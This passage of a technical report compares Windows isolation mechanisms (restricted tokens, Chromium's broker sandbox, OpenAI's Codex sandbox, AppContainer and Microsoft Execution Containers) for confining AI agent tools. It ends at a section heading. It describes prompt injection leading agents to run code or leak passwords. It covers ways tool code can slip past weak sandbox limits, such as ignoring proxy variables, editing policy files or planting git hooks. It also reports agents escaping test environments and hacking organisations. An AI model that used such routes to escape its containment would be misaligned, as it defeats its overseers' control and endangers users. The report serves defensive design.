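# Choosing an isolation mechanism for AI agent tools on Windows

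## Agent tools, Windows permissions and where a check runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions on a computer. The model itself produces only text, so an ordinary program called the harness arranges the actions. The harness sends the model the user's request and looks in the reply for an action to carry out. It then starts a tool to perform that action and returns the result to the model, which can then request another. A tool is any program, script or server that the harness calls in this way, such as a file search, a compiler or a command shell.

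An AI agent on a Windows PC changes files and sends network traffic through its tools, so most attempts to limit an agent work by limiting its tools. Windows offers many ways to do this, and they differ considerably in what they can stop. Microsoft built several of them for other purposes, such as scanning for viruses or synchronising cloud storage.

Many tools now come as separate servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which an application discovers and calls tools. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) distinguishes hosts (applications such as the code editor VS Code), clients, which send requests, and servers, which each offer a capability such as file access or search. The host and client together act as the harness, and the server is the tool. Other tool code is written while the agent runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security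 for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents often have a model write new code for each prompt, and that nobody has reviewed this code before it executes. The term "tool code" covers both the tool as its author shipped it and the commands or scripts that the model writes for it.

This report's recurring example comes from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October 2026 post that announced the general release of MXC, Microsoft's kit for running agent code inside sandboxes. A developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's repository, the folder that holds its source code, and to use the development tools that build and test the change. It may also need to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site reaches the public. It should not be able to change that configuration, but doing so may be the quickest way to finish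 the task. An agent that makes such a change could break the live site while taking what looks like a reasonable step in its task.

### Why a tool has its user's rights

A running program is a process, with its own memory. When a person logs on, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, a kernel object that identifies the person and lists their privileges, such as the privilege to manage the audit log. The token identifies the person by security identifiers (SIDs), one for the user account and one for each group the user belongs to. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy of this token. A new process receives a copy of its parent's token unless the programmer arranges something else, so the harness gets a copy when the user starts it, and a tool gets one when the harness starts the tool.

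That is why a tool can normally do whatever its user can do. Whatever its task, it can read the user's letters and saved passwords or delete their photographs. Nothing in an ordinary token shows whether a person or a model chose the action. Microsoft is working on that gap, and its *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tagging the processes and tokens that an agent drives. A tag helps an administrator work out afterwards who did what, but it doesn't remove any rights.

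Windows checks a process's token when the process tries to use a resource. Ordinary programs run in user mode, a restricted processor state in which code cannot access the hardware or the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel runs in kernel mode, without those restrictions. To open a file, a process must call into the kernel, which compares the token with the file's access control list (ACL). The ACL sets out which SIDs may or may not use the file and in what way. According to Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects*, this comparison happens before the calling code may proceed.

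Suppose Dana, the developer in the website example, owns the production configuration file and has read and write access through its ACL. A tool started by Dana's harness then tries to change the file.

1. The tool code calls the Windows function that opens a file, giving the path and the right it wants, here the right to write. Control passes to the kernel.
2. The kernel gathers what it needs for the check. Microsoft's *Access Checks* (2004) lists three inputs: the token, a mask of bits that stands for the requested rights, and the file's security descriptor, the record that contains its owner and its ACL.
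3. The kernel compares integrity levels. Each token carries one (low, medium, high or system), and a file without a label counts as medium. By default a process cannot write to anything above its own level, whatever the ACL allows. Dana's programs run at medium, so the request passes.
4. If the request includes the right to read or change the file's permissions, the kernel looks at the owner. Microsoft, in an older technical description of the check, has the kernel grant those rights when the owner's SID appears in the token. The tool has asked only to write, so nothing happens at this step.
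5. The kernel goes through the entries of the ACL in order. As Microsoft's *Access control lists* explains, it stops when the entries have allowed every requested right, or as soon as one of them denies any. It comes to the entry for Dana, finds Dana's SID in the token, and grants the write.
6. The kernel returns a handle, a reference to the open file that records the rights just granted. Later writes go through the handle, and the kernel does not read the ACL again.

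Every step worked as designed, and the tool can now overwrite the production configuration. Adding an entry that denies Dana write access would be a poor remedy because it would block Dana's own edits as well as the agent's. Because Dana owns the file, tool code with Dana's token could also request the right to change the file's permissions and then delete the entry, unless another entry, for a special SID called OWNER RIGHTS, removes that right from owners.

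An ACL can separate the agent from Dana only if the tool's token differs from Dana's. One way is to give the agent its own account, and Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a preview that did this. The user then shares files with the agent much as they would with a relative who has an account on the same PC. Process sandboxes achieve a similar result by removing rights from the token or adding a new identity to it.

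ACLs also leave room for error. The kernel reads the entries in order, so a denial has no effect if it comes after entries that already grant the requested access. A file with no ACL is open to everyone, but an empty ACL blocks all access. A mistake in a tool's access rules can go unnoticed until it causes a problem.

All this depends on the kernel being sound. An attacker who gets a malicious driver into it can skip the check or read any process's memory. Windows can guard against part of that risk with the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the kernel that is better known for running virtual machines. Under virtualization-based security (VBS), the hypervisor divides a single Windows installation into two virtual trust levels (VTLs). The normal kernel and all ordinary programs, including harnesses and their tools, run in VTL0. A much smaller secure kernel and a few protected programs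 run in VTL1. Code in VTL0, including the normal kernel, cannot read memory that VTL1 has marked as private.

### Four threats

In the website example, the model makes a mistake without any attacker involved. It misjudges what the developer would accept, or it invents a fact and acts on it. A modest barrier will stop many such errors if it covers the right files, because the tool code isn't written to get around it. However, it would be unwise to assume that every failure will be accidental. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article on planned European investigations, reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations.

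In a prompt injection attack, someone without direct access to the computer puts text into a web page, a document or a tool's result, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Microsoft calls this a confused deputy attack, meaning that a program uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who has none. In a simple chat application, the attack might leak a conversation, but Microsoft warns that with tools attached it could lead to full remote code execution, in which the attacker runs programs of their choice on the victim's machine.

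The tool itself may not be malicious. A command shell runs injected commands the same way it runs any others, so a rule that allows only reputable programs will not help much. Prompt injection also changes which rights are dangerous. Reading the production configuration is harmless in the original example, but if the file contains a password and the tool can reach the internet, an injected instruction can send the password out without breaking the example's file rule.

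A malicious or flawed third-party tool can do harm even if the model makes no mistake. Once the harness starts the tool, its author's code runs with the user's token and can search for secrets immediately or later. Microsoft's list of MCP risks includes several of this kind: servers that expose dangerous functions, servers written in haste with little security review, and public registries that could distribute malware. A careless server can be nearly as dangerous as a malicious one. If it pastes unchecked input into a command line, anyone who controls the input can control the command. A hostile author is also far more likely than an erring model to try to break the isolation barrier, for instance through a kernel bug.

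In the remaining case, the tool needs protection from the rest of the PC. Suppose the tool holds a software signing key or a company database password, and malware on the PC already has the same user's rights, an administrator's rights, or control of the normal kernel. The defender now trusts the tool and distrusts everything around it. A sandbox around the tool doesn't help because it limits what the tool can reach but doesn't stop the surrounding system from reading the tool's secrets.

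Isolation does not fix every problem on Microsoft's list. When Microsoft wrote the list, MCP's authentication was optional and inconsistent, and a server that accepts requests from the wrong client will still carry them out inside any sandbox.

### Questions to ask of each mechanism

The Windows mechanisms differ in which code the designer distrusts, where the tool code runs, where the policy check runs, whether the check comes before or after the action, and what drawbacks each mechanism has.

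The choice of mechanism depends first on whether the distrusted code is inside or outside the isolation boundary, because a mechanism designed for the opposite case gives no protection. AppContainer, the process sandbox built into Windows, limits what distrusted code inside it can reach. A VBS enclave, a region of a process that runs in VTL1, protects trusted code from everything outside the enclave. Putting a malicious tool's code in an enclave would hide its memory from security software, and the rest of the process would keep the user's token and the access it grants.

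Where the tool code runs determines how much else is exposed if that code is compromised. It may share a process with the harness, as a plug-in often does, or have its own process, logon session or virtual machine. In the arrangement Microsoft outlines for coding agents, the agent stays in the user's session while its tool calls and generated code run inside containers. The harness then keeps the user's full rights, as does any plug-in it loads into its own process. MXC can also contain the harness or the whole agent, which restricts the harness and those plug-ins too, but the policy's author must then anticipate everything the harness needs.

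The policy check is the code that decides whether an action may go ahead. Microsoft writes in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that "An agent cannot be its own security authority", and the same holds for a tool. If the check runs in the tool's own process, hostile tool code can overwrite it or bypass it by calling the kernel directly. Even if the check runs in the harness, an unconfined tool can tamper with the harness, because Windows ordinarily lets one process open and alter another that belongs to the same user at the same integrity level.

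Even a check in a separate, trusted process may cover too little. In 2025, Microsoft proposed routing all traffic between MCP clients and servers on Windows through a trusted proxy, which could ask for the user's consent and keep a log. The proxy can refuse a request to a server, but a server with the user's token can still open a file by calling the kernel directly, bypassing the proxy. A check on requests therefore also needs a boundary that the tool code can cross only through calls that the kernel or the hypervisor controls.

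Whether a check can prevent harm or only report it depends on when it runs. The file check above runs before a write, so it can block the write. The same security descriptor can also hold a second list, the system ACL, that makes Windows record attempts to access the file in its security log. That record may be enough if a file is deleted and there is a backup, but it can't undo the leak of a password that has already left the machine.

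Isolation adds start-up time, memory use and some delay on each operation, which matter most for a coding agent that runs hundreds of short commands. Microsoft recommends process isolation for such agents because the developer's cycle of editing and testing has to stay quick. The work of writing, signing, testing and maintaining a policy or program is easier to overlook. Even the website policy has to allow for every folder that the build tools use. If it omits one, the build fails, and a hurried developer may well grant access to the whole disk.

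### What Microsoft undertakes to repair

An isolation mechanism is more useful if someone fixes it when it fails. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, whose latest revision is dated 24 October 2024, sets out which vulnerabilities the company intends to fix with a security update. A vulnerability qualifies if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft then intends to issue an update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of a month. Otherwise, by default, it considers fixing the flaw in a later version of Windows.

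A security boundary in this sense separates code and data with different levels of trust. Microsoft names ten such boundaries, but two of them, between the device and the network and between websites in a browser, matter little when choosing how to confine a local tool. The table lists the other eight, along with the features and exclusions most relevant to agent tools.

| Line or mechanism | Microsoft's class | Scope or exclusion |
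|---|---|---|
| User mode to kernel | Security boundary | Covers attacks by processes without administrator rights |
| One process to another | Security boundary | Covers access by unauthorised processes only |
| AppContainer | Security boundary | Covers access beyond the container's capabilities |
| One user or logon session to another | Security boundaries | Cover access without authorisation |
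| Hyper-V virtual machines | Security boundary | Includes Hyper-V isolated containers |
| VTL0 to VTL1, and VBS enclaves | Security boundaries | The secure kernel can always read an enclave |
| Access control on files and other resources | Security feature, serviced | Covers access without explicit authorisation |
| App Control for Business (listed as WDAC) | Security feature, serviced | Excludes bypasses through permitted programs or with administrator rights |
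| AppLocker, User Account Control, Controlled Folder Access | Defence in depth | No update by default |
| Administrator to normal kernel | Not a boundary | Administrators can switch protections off |
| Windows Server Containers | Not a boundary | Microsoft advises against them for mutually hostile tenants |

The process boundary covers only "unauthorised" access. A tool that reads the harness's memory using the same user's token usually doesn't breach it, because Windows authorised the access. The boundary therefore gives little protection between a harness and an unconfined tool, even though it is on the same list as virtual machines.

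Administrator rights weaken many of the other security boundaries. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted base of Windows and does not treat the step from administrator to normal kernel as a breach, so a tool that runs with those rights is already past most of the normal kernel's protection. This exception for administrators does not extend to the secure kernel, which Microsoft added to the kernel boundary in the October 2024 revision. The same revision added a separate boundary for VBS enclaves.

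App Control and AppLocker both restrict which programs may run, but App Control is a serviced feature and AppLocker is only defence in depth. Microsoft intends to fix any flaw that lets someone run a forbidden program under App Control without administrator rights or the help of a permitted program. It makes no such promise for AppLocker. The exclusion for permitted programs weakens App Control as a defence for agents, because a prompt injection typically works through a shell or script interpreter that the developer deliberately allowed.

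Microsoft counts a component as a boundary only if it explicitly names it as one, and it does not name integrity levels or the monitoring interfaces AMSI and ETW. Its classes describe what Microsoft commits to fixing, which is only loosely related to how often a barrier fails. They also cover only flaws in Windows, not policy mistakes, so Microsoft would have nothing to fix if Dana's policy accidentally gave the agent write access to the production configuration.

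## Restricted tokens and the broker/target sandbox

A program can start another process with fewer rights than its own by copying its token, weakening the copy and launching the process with this restricted token. The program can delete privileges from the copy. It can mark a SID as deny-only, so that the kernel still applies ACL entries that deny access to that SID but ignores entries that grant it. It can also add a second list of SIDs, called restricting SIDs. The kernel then checks the ACL twice, once for the ordinary SIDs and once for the restricting ones, and grants only the access that both checks allow.

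A harness could use such a token to start a tool with fewer rights than Dana has, even though the token still contains Dana's SID. Deciding how many rights to remove is difficult, because a mild restriction leaves the tool able to do harm and a severe one stops ordinary programs from starting. The browser project Chromium removes nearly all rights and has a second process perform the few actions the confined code needs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, mostly allows reading and restricts writing and network access.

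### Chromium's broker and target

Google and Microsoft build Chrome and Edge from Chromium, an open-source project. A browser has much the same problem as a harness because it runs strangers' code on the user's PC. *Sandbox*, Chromium's design document, tells developers to assume that confined code turns malicious almost as soon as it starts running.

The design uses a broker process and one or more target processes. The targets run the untrusted code. The broker keeps the user's ordinary rights, sets the policy for each target and starts it. In Chromium, the main browser process is the broker, and the targets include the renderers, which turn a web page's code into what appears on the screen. The design needs no kernel driver or administrator rights, but it can confine only whole processes, so untrusted code needs a process of its own.

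The restricted token provides most of the sandbox's protection. For a renderer, the broker starts from the user's token, removes every privilege and marks every SID as deny-only except the one for the current logon session. The only restricting SID is the null SID, which represents a group with no members. Almost no ACL grants access to that SID, so the second pass of the access check fails for almost every file on the PC, including the user's own.

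Some actions, such as changing the screen resolution, have no ACL for the kernel to check. The broker therefore places each renderer in a job object, which applies limits to a group of processes. The job prevents the renderer from using the clipboard, changing display settings, or starting other processes.

Programs with windows on the same desktop can also send each other messages, which Windows checks only against a rule about integrity levels. Malicious code could use these messages to operate a more privileged program. Chromium puts its targets on a separate, invisible desktop, which uses about 4 MB of memory. It also runs renderers at the untrusted integrity level, one step below low. The design document describes this as "a bit redundant" given the other restrictions, but the lower level has no visible effect on performance and may help if one of those restrictions fails.

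A process with so few rights could not start normally, because Windows uses many undocumented resources while it loads a program. The target's first thread therefore has a stronger token during start-up. Once the target has what it needs, it calls `LowerToken`, which permanently discards the stronger token. Any sensitive handles that are still open remain usable, so malicious code could escape through one that the developer forgot to close.

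### One request to open a file

The broker can make exceptions to these restrictions. In an example from Chromium's document, a rule lets a target read files in `c:\temp\app_log` whose names begin with "d" and end in ".dmp", such as `domino.dmp`. The broker has to add such rules before it starts the target and cannot change them afterwards.

1. Code in the target calls the usual Windows function for opening a file. The broker has patched this function in the target's memory so that the call goes to Chromium's sandbox library, which is also inside the target.
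2. The library compares the request with its own copy of the policy. This saves time, because a request that no rule could allow need not go any further. Here a rule matches, so the library sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker checks the request again, in its own process. It can refuse, go ahead, or go ahead with different parameters.
4. The broker opens the file for reading. The kernel compares the broker's token with the file's ACL, so a rule can never give the target more access than the user has.
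5. The broker copies the resulting handle into the target, and the library returns it to the code that made the original call.
6. The target reads the file through the handle. The handle permits reading only, so an attempt to write through it fails.

Malicious code can bypass this route because it shares a process with the patched function and the library's copy of the policy. It can undo the patch, alter the policy or call the kernel directly, but none of these gives it access to the file. The kernel checks the restricted token and denies direct calls, and the broker checks forged requests against its own copy of the rules. Chromium therefore says that the interception provides compatibility and no security. It lets code that expects to open files in the ordinary way keep working when it no longer has the right to do so.

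The kernel and the broker therefore have to be sound. Code in the target can still call the kernel, and a kernel bug might let it escape. Chromium blocks renderers from the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, which leaves fewer bugs they can exploit. The token gives no protection on FAT32 drives, which are common among USB sticks, because FAT32 has no ACLs. Antivirus products can also weaken the sandbox if they inject code into every process.

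A bug in the broker could be just as serious, since the broker has the user's full rights and takes requests from code it must treat as hostile. Microsoft's servicing criteria cover Windows, not the broker, so the broker's developer would have to find and fix that bug.

### Ordinary developer tools

Chromium can use such a restrictive token because its developers build the target. They link the sandbox library into the program, have the browser open most of what a renderer needs, and call `LowerToken` at the right moment. Developers of a new agent tool could do the same. For example, a tool that extracts text from untrusted documents could have a broker open each document and pass a read-only handle to the parser. The parser, where an attacker is most likely to find a bug, would then need no access to the disk.

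A coding agent mostly runs programs that weren't written for this sandbox. Git, for example, never calls `LowerToken`, so its first thread would keep the more permissive start-up token, while any other thread would have almost no access. A build tool normally starts compilers and test programs, but the job object would forbid it from starting them.

The developer could choose looser settings from Chromium's seven token levels and five job levels, and add broker rules for the files each tool needs. But those rules have to be in place before the tool starts, and a coding agent may decide which programs to run and which files they should use only while it is working. Chromium's design also assumes that well-behaved code will rarely need the broker. A compiler that had to send thousands of file requests to another process would run more slowly.

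### What OpenAI wanted for Codex

Codex runs its harness on the developer's PC and its model in the cloud. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (2026), David Wiesen explains how OpenAI confined the commands that the harness runs for the model. When Wiesen joined the team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run commands without restriction.

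OpenAI wanted commands on Windows to have the same default limits as on other systems. Commands should be able to read almost any file, write only in the workspace (the folder where the user starts Codex), and use the internet only if the user allows it. These limits also had to apply to every process a command starts. The team considered and rejected three existing Windows mechanisms.

AppContainer offered strong isolation by giving a process only the capabilities listed for it. Wiesen found it suitable for apps whose developers know in advance what the app will need, but Codex runs shells, package managers and whatever other programs the model chooses.

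Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would run ordinary software behind an even stronger boundary. However, Codex has to work with the user's own files and tools, and the virtual machine's separate desktop would have to be set up and connected to them each time. Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox, so many individual developers couldn't have used it.

Integrity levels looked simpler, since OpenAI could run Codex at low integrity and label the workspace low so that Codex could write there and almost nowhere else. But that label would remove the workspace's integrity barrier against every low-integrity process on the PC. This is risky for a developer's source code, because anything written there may later run with the developer's full rights.

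### The two checks on a write

OpenAI's first prototype gave the sandbox its own identity. Windows accepts SIDs in ACLs even if they belong to no user or group, so Codex created a synthetic SID named `sandbox-write`. It added ACL entries that gave this SID write, execute and delete access to the workspace and any other folder the user had configured as writable. It also added entries that denied the SID write access to the workspace's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

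Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token. With this type of restricted token, the kernel makes the second pass through the ACL only when the process requests write access. The ordinary SIDs in the token were still Dana's. The restricting SIDs were `sandbox-write`, the SID for the current logon session, and Everyone, a built-in group that includes all users. To write, the command needed permission both as Dana and as at least one of the restricting SIDs.

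The table applies the two checks to the website example, with the repository as the workspace and the production configuration outside it.

| What the tool code tries to do | Check on Dana's SIDs | Check on the restricting SIDs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `index.html` in the workspace | Passes | Passes, because `sandbox-write` has access | Allowed |
| Change `.git\config` in the workspace | Passes | Fails, because an entry denies `sandbox-write` | Refused |
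| Change the production configuration | Passes | Fails, because no entry grants access to a restricting SID | Refused |
| Read the production configuration | Passes | Does not apply to reading | Allowed |
| Change a file outside the workspace that Everyone may write | Passes | Passes, because Everyone has access | Allowed |

Without the denial, the `.git` folder would inherit the write permission that Codex put on the workspace. The deny entry is set on the folder itself, and an ACL usually lists such entries before inherited ones, so the kernel reaches it first. Git can run scripts stored in this folder, known as hooks. If tool code could write to `.git`, it could plant a hook that could run when Dana later used Git outside the sandbox. Commands that commit changes also need to write to `.git`, so they fail inside the sandbox.

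Dana can still edit everything as before, because Dana's ordinary programs do not have `sandbox-write` in their tokens.

The last row of the table shows a real weakness. OpenAI's *Windows*, the documentation page for Codex on Windows, explains that Codex may warn about folders that Everyone can write to, because the sandbox cannot fully protect them. Correcting the folders' permissions fixes this, but a developer on a company PC may need help to do it.

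### Limits that a program could ignore

The prototype had no comparable way to control the network. OpenAI wanted it to work without administrator rights, which a program generally needs to add rules to Windows Firewall. Codex instead changed each command's environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to the processes it starts.

Many programs send web traffic through the proxy server specified in an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Codex set it to an address on the same PC where no proxy was listening, so connections failed. Another variable made Git's SSH connections fail immediately. Codex also put a folder of dummy `ssh` and `scp` programs at the start of the search path, so that commands would find them before the real ones.

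These measures stopped much ordinary traffic, but Wiesen calls them only "advisory". A program could ignore the variables, run the real `ssh` from its full path or open a network connection directly. Malicious code would do this on purpose, and many harmless programs would do it because they contain their own networking code.

Windows Firewall would enforce a block outside the tool's process, but none of its rules could select only the prototype's sandboxed processes. A rule for the user would also have blocked Dana's browser, because the tools still ran as Dana. Firewall rules cannot match a restricting SID such as `sandbox-write`. A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed the Git and Python processes that Codex started, and a rule for `python.exe` would also have blocked the Python programs that Dana ran directly. A port rule was unsuitable because OpenAI wanted to block all outbound traffic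 from one group of processes without affecting any others.

Chromium blocks network access by adding AppContainer attributes to its restricted token without granting any network capability. OpenAI had already ruled out AppContainer for Codex, so it needed another identity that firewall rules could match.

### Two accounts, a setup program and a command runner

OpenAI dropped its goal of avoiding administrator rights and created two local Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands now run under one of these accounts, still with a write-restricted token and the same kinds of restricting SIDs. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account, so Codex controls whether a command can use the network just by choosing which account runs it.

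This also changes the first of the two checks on a write, because the kernel now checks the sandbox account's rights instead of Dana's. The account therefore needs its own permission to write in the workspace. The token doesn't contain Dana's SID, so tool code cannot use an owner's rights to change the permissions on Dana's files. The harness still runs as Dana, so the boundary between users, which Microsoft issues security fixes for, now separates it from the commands it starts.

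A separate setup program does the work that needs administrator rights, so `codex.exe`, the harness, never needs to run as an administrator. The setup program creates the accounts, the synthetic SID and the firewall rules, or checks the rules if they already exist. It also encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the sandbox accounts cannot read them, because otherwise a command in the offline account might log on to the online one and get around the firewall.

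OpenAI uses a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, to start commands in the sandbox. The harness starts the runner under the sandbox account with an unrestricted token. The runner then makes a restricted copy of its own token and uses that to start the command. OpenAI added the runner because `codex.exe` could log on as the sandbox user and restrict the resulting token, but lacked the privilege to start a process with it reliably.

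The runner has to be safe from the commands it starts. According to git.halfakop.ru's *Commit Graph*, a copy of OpenAI's change log, Codex keeps the runner in a folder where the sandbox accounts can read and execute it but not modify it. If a command could replace the runner, later commands might start without the restricted token.

Like Chromium's broker, the harness, the setup program and the runner set the policy and start the confined process, but they don't open files on its behalf. When Git or a compiler opens a file, it calls the kernel as usual, and the kernel allows or refuses the request based on the process's token and the file's ACL. An unmodified program can therefore run at its normal speed if the ACLs already grant the access it needs.

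### What the Codex design costs

Setup requires administrator rights, which is a particular problem on company PCs, where policy may forbid new local accounts or firewall changes. OpenAI's documentation also describes a case where setup succeeds but Windows then blocks the sandbox accounts from logging on, so every command fails with error 1385.

Codex still offers the earlier design, called "unelevated", for PCs where the full setup does not work. Both versions now use a private desktop by default, as Chromium does, but the unelevated one still relies on environment variables to limit network access. Codex can switch to the unelevated version when setup fails, so developers who need the firewall should check which version is running.

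ACL changes can be slow because Windows may have to update many files and folders. This also makes the sandbox policy awkward to change. On macOS, Codex can generate a new policy file for the built-in sandbox, but on Windows it may have to rewrite permissions across the disk. This is a bigger problem for a team that often changes which folders its agent may use than for a developer who works in one repository for months.

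Those permissions also stay on the real file system. Wiesen considers this "not particularly invasive" in the prototype, because the entries concern a SID that only the sandbox uses. The redesign made broader changes. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, so the new accounts could not read many of the files that Dana could. The setup program grants them read access to Dana's profile and to shared folders such as `C:\Program Files`. It does this in the background to avoid delaying the user. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort, so a command may still fail because it lacks read access.

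This broke other software. OpenSSH, the standard SSH program, rejects a private key that other users can read, and the new permissions let the sandbox accounts read those keys. OpenAI confirmed the problem in February 2026 by changing Codex to stop granting the accounts access to the `.ssh` folder, where the keys are, and to a few others. The technology site Gadget Hacks reports that users also blamed the new permissions for faults in the Vivaldi browser and in Cricut Design Space, a craft program, but the evidence for those faults is weaker because it consists of complaints in a single online thread.

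Even with that fix, broad read access is the largest gap in the default policy. The offline account stops a command from sending a stolen password directly to an attacker. But the harness returns the command's output to the model, so a secret that the command prints can still reach OpenAI's servers. If the user has allowed network access, an injected command can send the secret anywhere. A second copy of the *Commit graph* change log records that OpenAI added support for restricted reading to the elevated sandbox in March 2026. A developer who uses it has to work out which folders the tools need. Codex has a command that makes another folder readable for the current session, so an omission is easier to correct.

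OpenAI has kept changing the sandbox since Wiesen's account appeared in May 2026. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers a network proxy as part of the implementation and gives an example of running an MCP server inside the sandbox, which extends its use beyond the commands that Codex itself runs. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a record of one OpenAI developer's work, shows that Codex also gained the option of using Microsoft's MXC in September, though the setting that prefers it is off by default.

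## AppContainer and Microsoft Execution Containers

Codex's sandbox lets commands read most of Dana's files, and it relies on two extra Windows accounts because firewall rules cannot match its synthetic SID. By default, a process in AppContainer, the process sandbox built into Windows, can read or write almost none of its user's files, and firewall rules can match its identity. Microsoft introduced AppContainer for Windows Store apps, whose developers declare in advance what each app will use. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) adapts AppContainer and several other sandboxes to the code that an AI agent runs.

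### How AppContainer confines a process

An AppContainer gets its identity from a name that the launching program chooses. Windows turns the name into a package SID, which begins with `S-1-15-2`. The same name always produces the same SID, so permissions granted to the container still apply the next time it runs.

The launching program also lists the container's capabilities, each of which allows one kind of access. For example, `internetClient` allows outbound internet connections, and `registryRead` allows the process to read machine-wide settings in the Windows registry. Each capability has its own SID, which Windows puts in the new process's token along with the package SID. The user's SIDs stay in the token too. If the confined process starts other processes, they join the same container by default.

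The kernel makes an extra check whenever such a process tries to open a file:

1. It checks the ACL against the SIDs of the user and the user's groups, as it would for any other program.
2. It goes through the ACL again for the container. This time only entries for the package SID, one of its capabilities, or ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES can grant access. ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES is a built-in group that covers ordinary AppContainers.
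3. It grants only the rights that both checks allow.

This works much like the restricting SIDs on a Chromium renderer. Unlike Codex's write-restricted token, it covers reading as well as writing. The ACL on one of Dana's letters grants access to Dana but not to any package, so a tool in an AppContainer passes the first check and fails the second. Windows system folders usually have an entry for ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES, and without it a confined program could not load the libraries it needs to start.

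AppContainer processes also run at low integrity, but they can write to an ordinary medium-integrity file if its ACL explicitly grants the package write access. A developer can therefore open a folder to one container without relabelling it for every low-integrity process on the PC. OpenAI decided against using integrity levels for Codex because of this relabelling.

A stricter version, the less-privileged AppContainer (LPAC), removes the process from the ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES group. The process can then use only what an ACL grants to ALL RESTRICTED APPLICATION PACKAGES, its own package or its capabilities. It cannot read many system files and registry settings that an ordinary AppContainer can. LPAC is better suited to a small tool that its developer can test thoroughly, such as a document parser, than to a compiler.

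### Why a program must know its needs in advance

Windows fixes a container's capabilities when it creates the process, and the process cannot add more to its own token. File permissions can change while the tool is running. The kernel reads the ACL each time a program opens a file, so a harness could add an entry for another folder. But the harness first has to identify which folder the tool needs, which usually happens when something fails.

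The developer of a photo app can work out before release what access the app needs. But Dana's coding agent may decide to run a new test program halfway through a task. That program might load Node.js from one folder, packages from another and temporary files from a third. If the container lacks access to any of these folders, the build stops with an error that may not mention the sandbox. This is why OpenAI rejected AppContainer for Codex.

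Capabilities are also coarse. A tool that needs to reach only one package registry gets access to the whole internet through `internetClient`, unless the developer adds a firewall rule or another filter.

### One policy for several sandboxes

With MXC, the developer still has to list what a tool will use, but can do so in a single policy that covers files, the network and the user interface. A launcher then translates the policy into the settings of a particular sandbox. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces this process through the source code that Microsoft published in June. On Windows the launcher is `wxc-exec.exe`, which reads a JSON configuration, selects a sandbox, starts the command inside it and returns the output and exit code.

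MXC's default sandbox on Windows is the process container, which is built on AppContainer. Developers can choose a separate logon session or a virtual machine instead. On Linux and macOS, MXC uses those systems' own sandboxes. A harness that runs on all three systems can therefore reuse most of its policy code, although the sandboxes don't all support the same limits.

For the website example, a policy in the June preview's format might look like this:

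```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Work\\website"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Deploy\\config", "C:\\Tools\\node"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 30000
}
```

The tool can change the repository and read the production configuration and the Node.js program folder. It cannot use the network, and it must finish within 30 seconds. Version 1.0 changed some of the wording. In the sample in CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), the network rule is `egress: { default: 'deny' }`.

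In its October announcement, Microsoft stresses that the policy stays outside the workload's control, so generated code cannot grant itself more access. That protection depends partly on the harness. If Dana's harness kept its policy file inside `C:\Work\website`, a tool could edit the file and get wider access the next time it ran.

### Where the file check runs

The process container can enforce the file rules in three ways. In the June code, MXC used the strongest one that both the PC and the MXC build supported.

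The preferred way is a single Windows function, `CreateProcessInSandbox`, which in June still had the prefix `Experimental_`. MXC packs the policy into a binary structure and passes it to the function with a container name. Windows then creates the AppContainer, applies the limits and starts the process. According to Microsoft's reference page, *Create Process in Sandbox*, Windows grants access to the listed folders through BFS policies. Microsoft expands BFS as Bound File System, while Holmwood calls it the Brokered File System. BFS uses a kernel driver, so the check runs outside the tool's process, and the policy doesn't change the ACLs on the user's files.

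MXC leaves the ACLs unchanged, so it has no entries to remove afterwards. Container names need some care because two sandboxes with the same name share an AppContainer profile and its permissions. If a harness used one name for all its tasks, a tool working on the website might be able to open a folder that Dana had allowed only for another project.

The function also refuses some unsafe or ambiguous requests:

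- It rejects a name that belongs to an installed app package, because the sandbox could otherwise inherit that app's permissions.
- It fails if it cannot recognise one of the requested capabilities, instead of starting the process with a different sandbox from the one the developer asked for.
- It returns an error if the caller lists file paths but leaves AppContainer switched off. This matters because AppContainer is off by default.
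- It treats write access to a drive root such as `C:\` as access to the root folder alone. A hurried developer therefore cannot open the whole disk by listing `C:\` as writable.

On a PC without this function, MXC can build the AppContainer itself and still use BFS for the files. It runs the Windows program `bfscfg.exe` to register each folder as read-only or writable for the container. When the command finishes, MXC clears all the container's file rules with one more call. MXC starts `bfscfg.exe` from its full path in the Windows system folder, so an attacker who changes the search path cannot substitute another program or force MXC to fall back to a weaker method. Holmwood found that the standard June build left this option out, so only developers who enabled it when compiling MXC could use it.

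The remaining method changes the ACLs on the user's files. MXC adds an entry for the package SID to each folder in the policy, and the kernel's ordinary access check then enforces the rules. This check is as hard for the tool to bypass as the others, but MXC has to remove every entry afterwards. It records each change in a file and reverses the changes when the command ends, including after a crash it can catch or when the user presses Ctrl-C. If the PC loses power, the entries stay until MXC next starts and finds its records. Because the entries grant access only to that package SID, a program outside the container can't use them.

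### One allowed and one refused write

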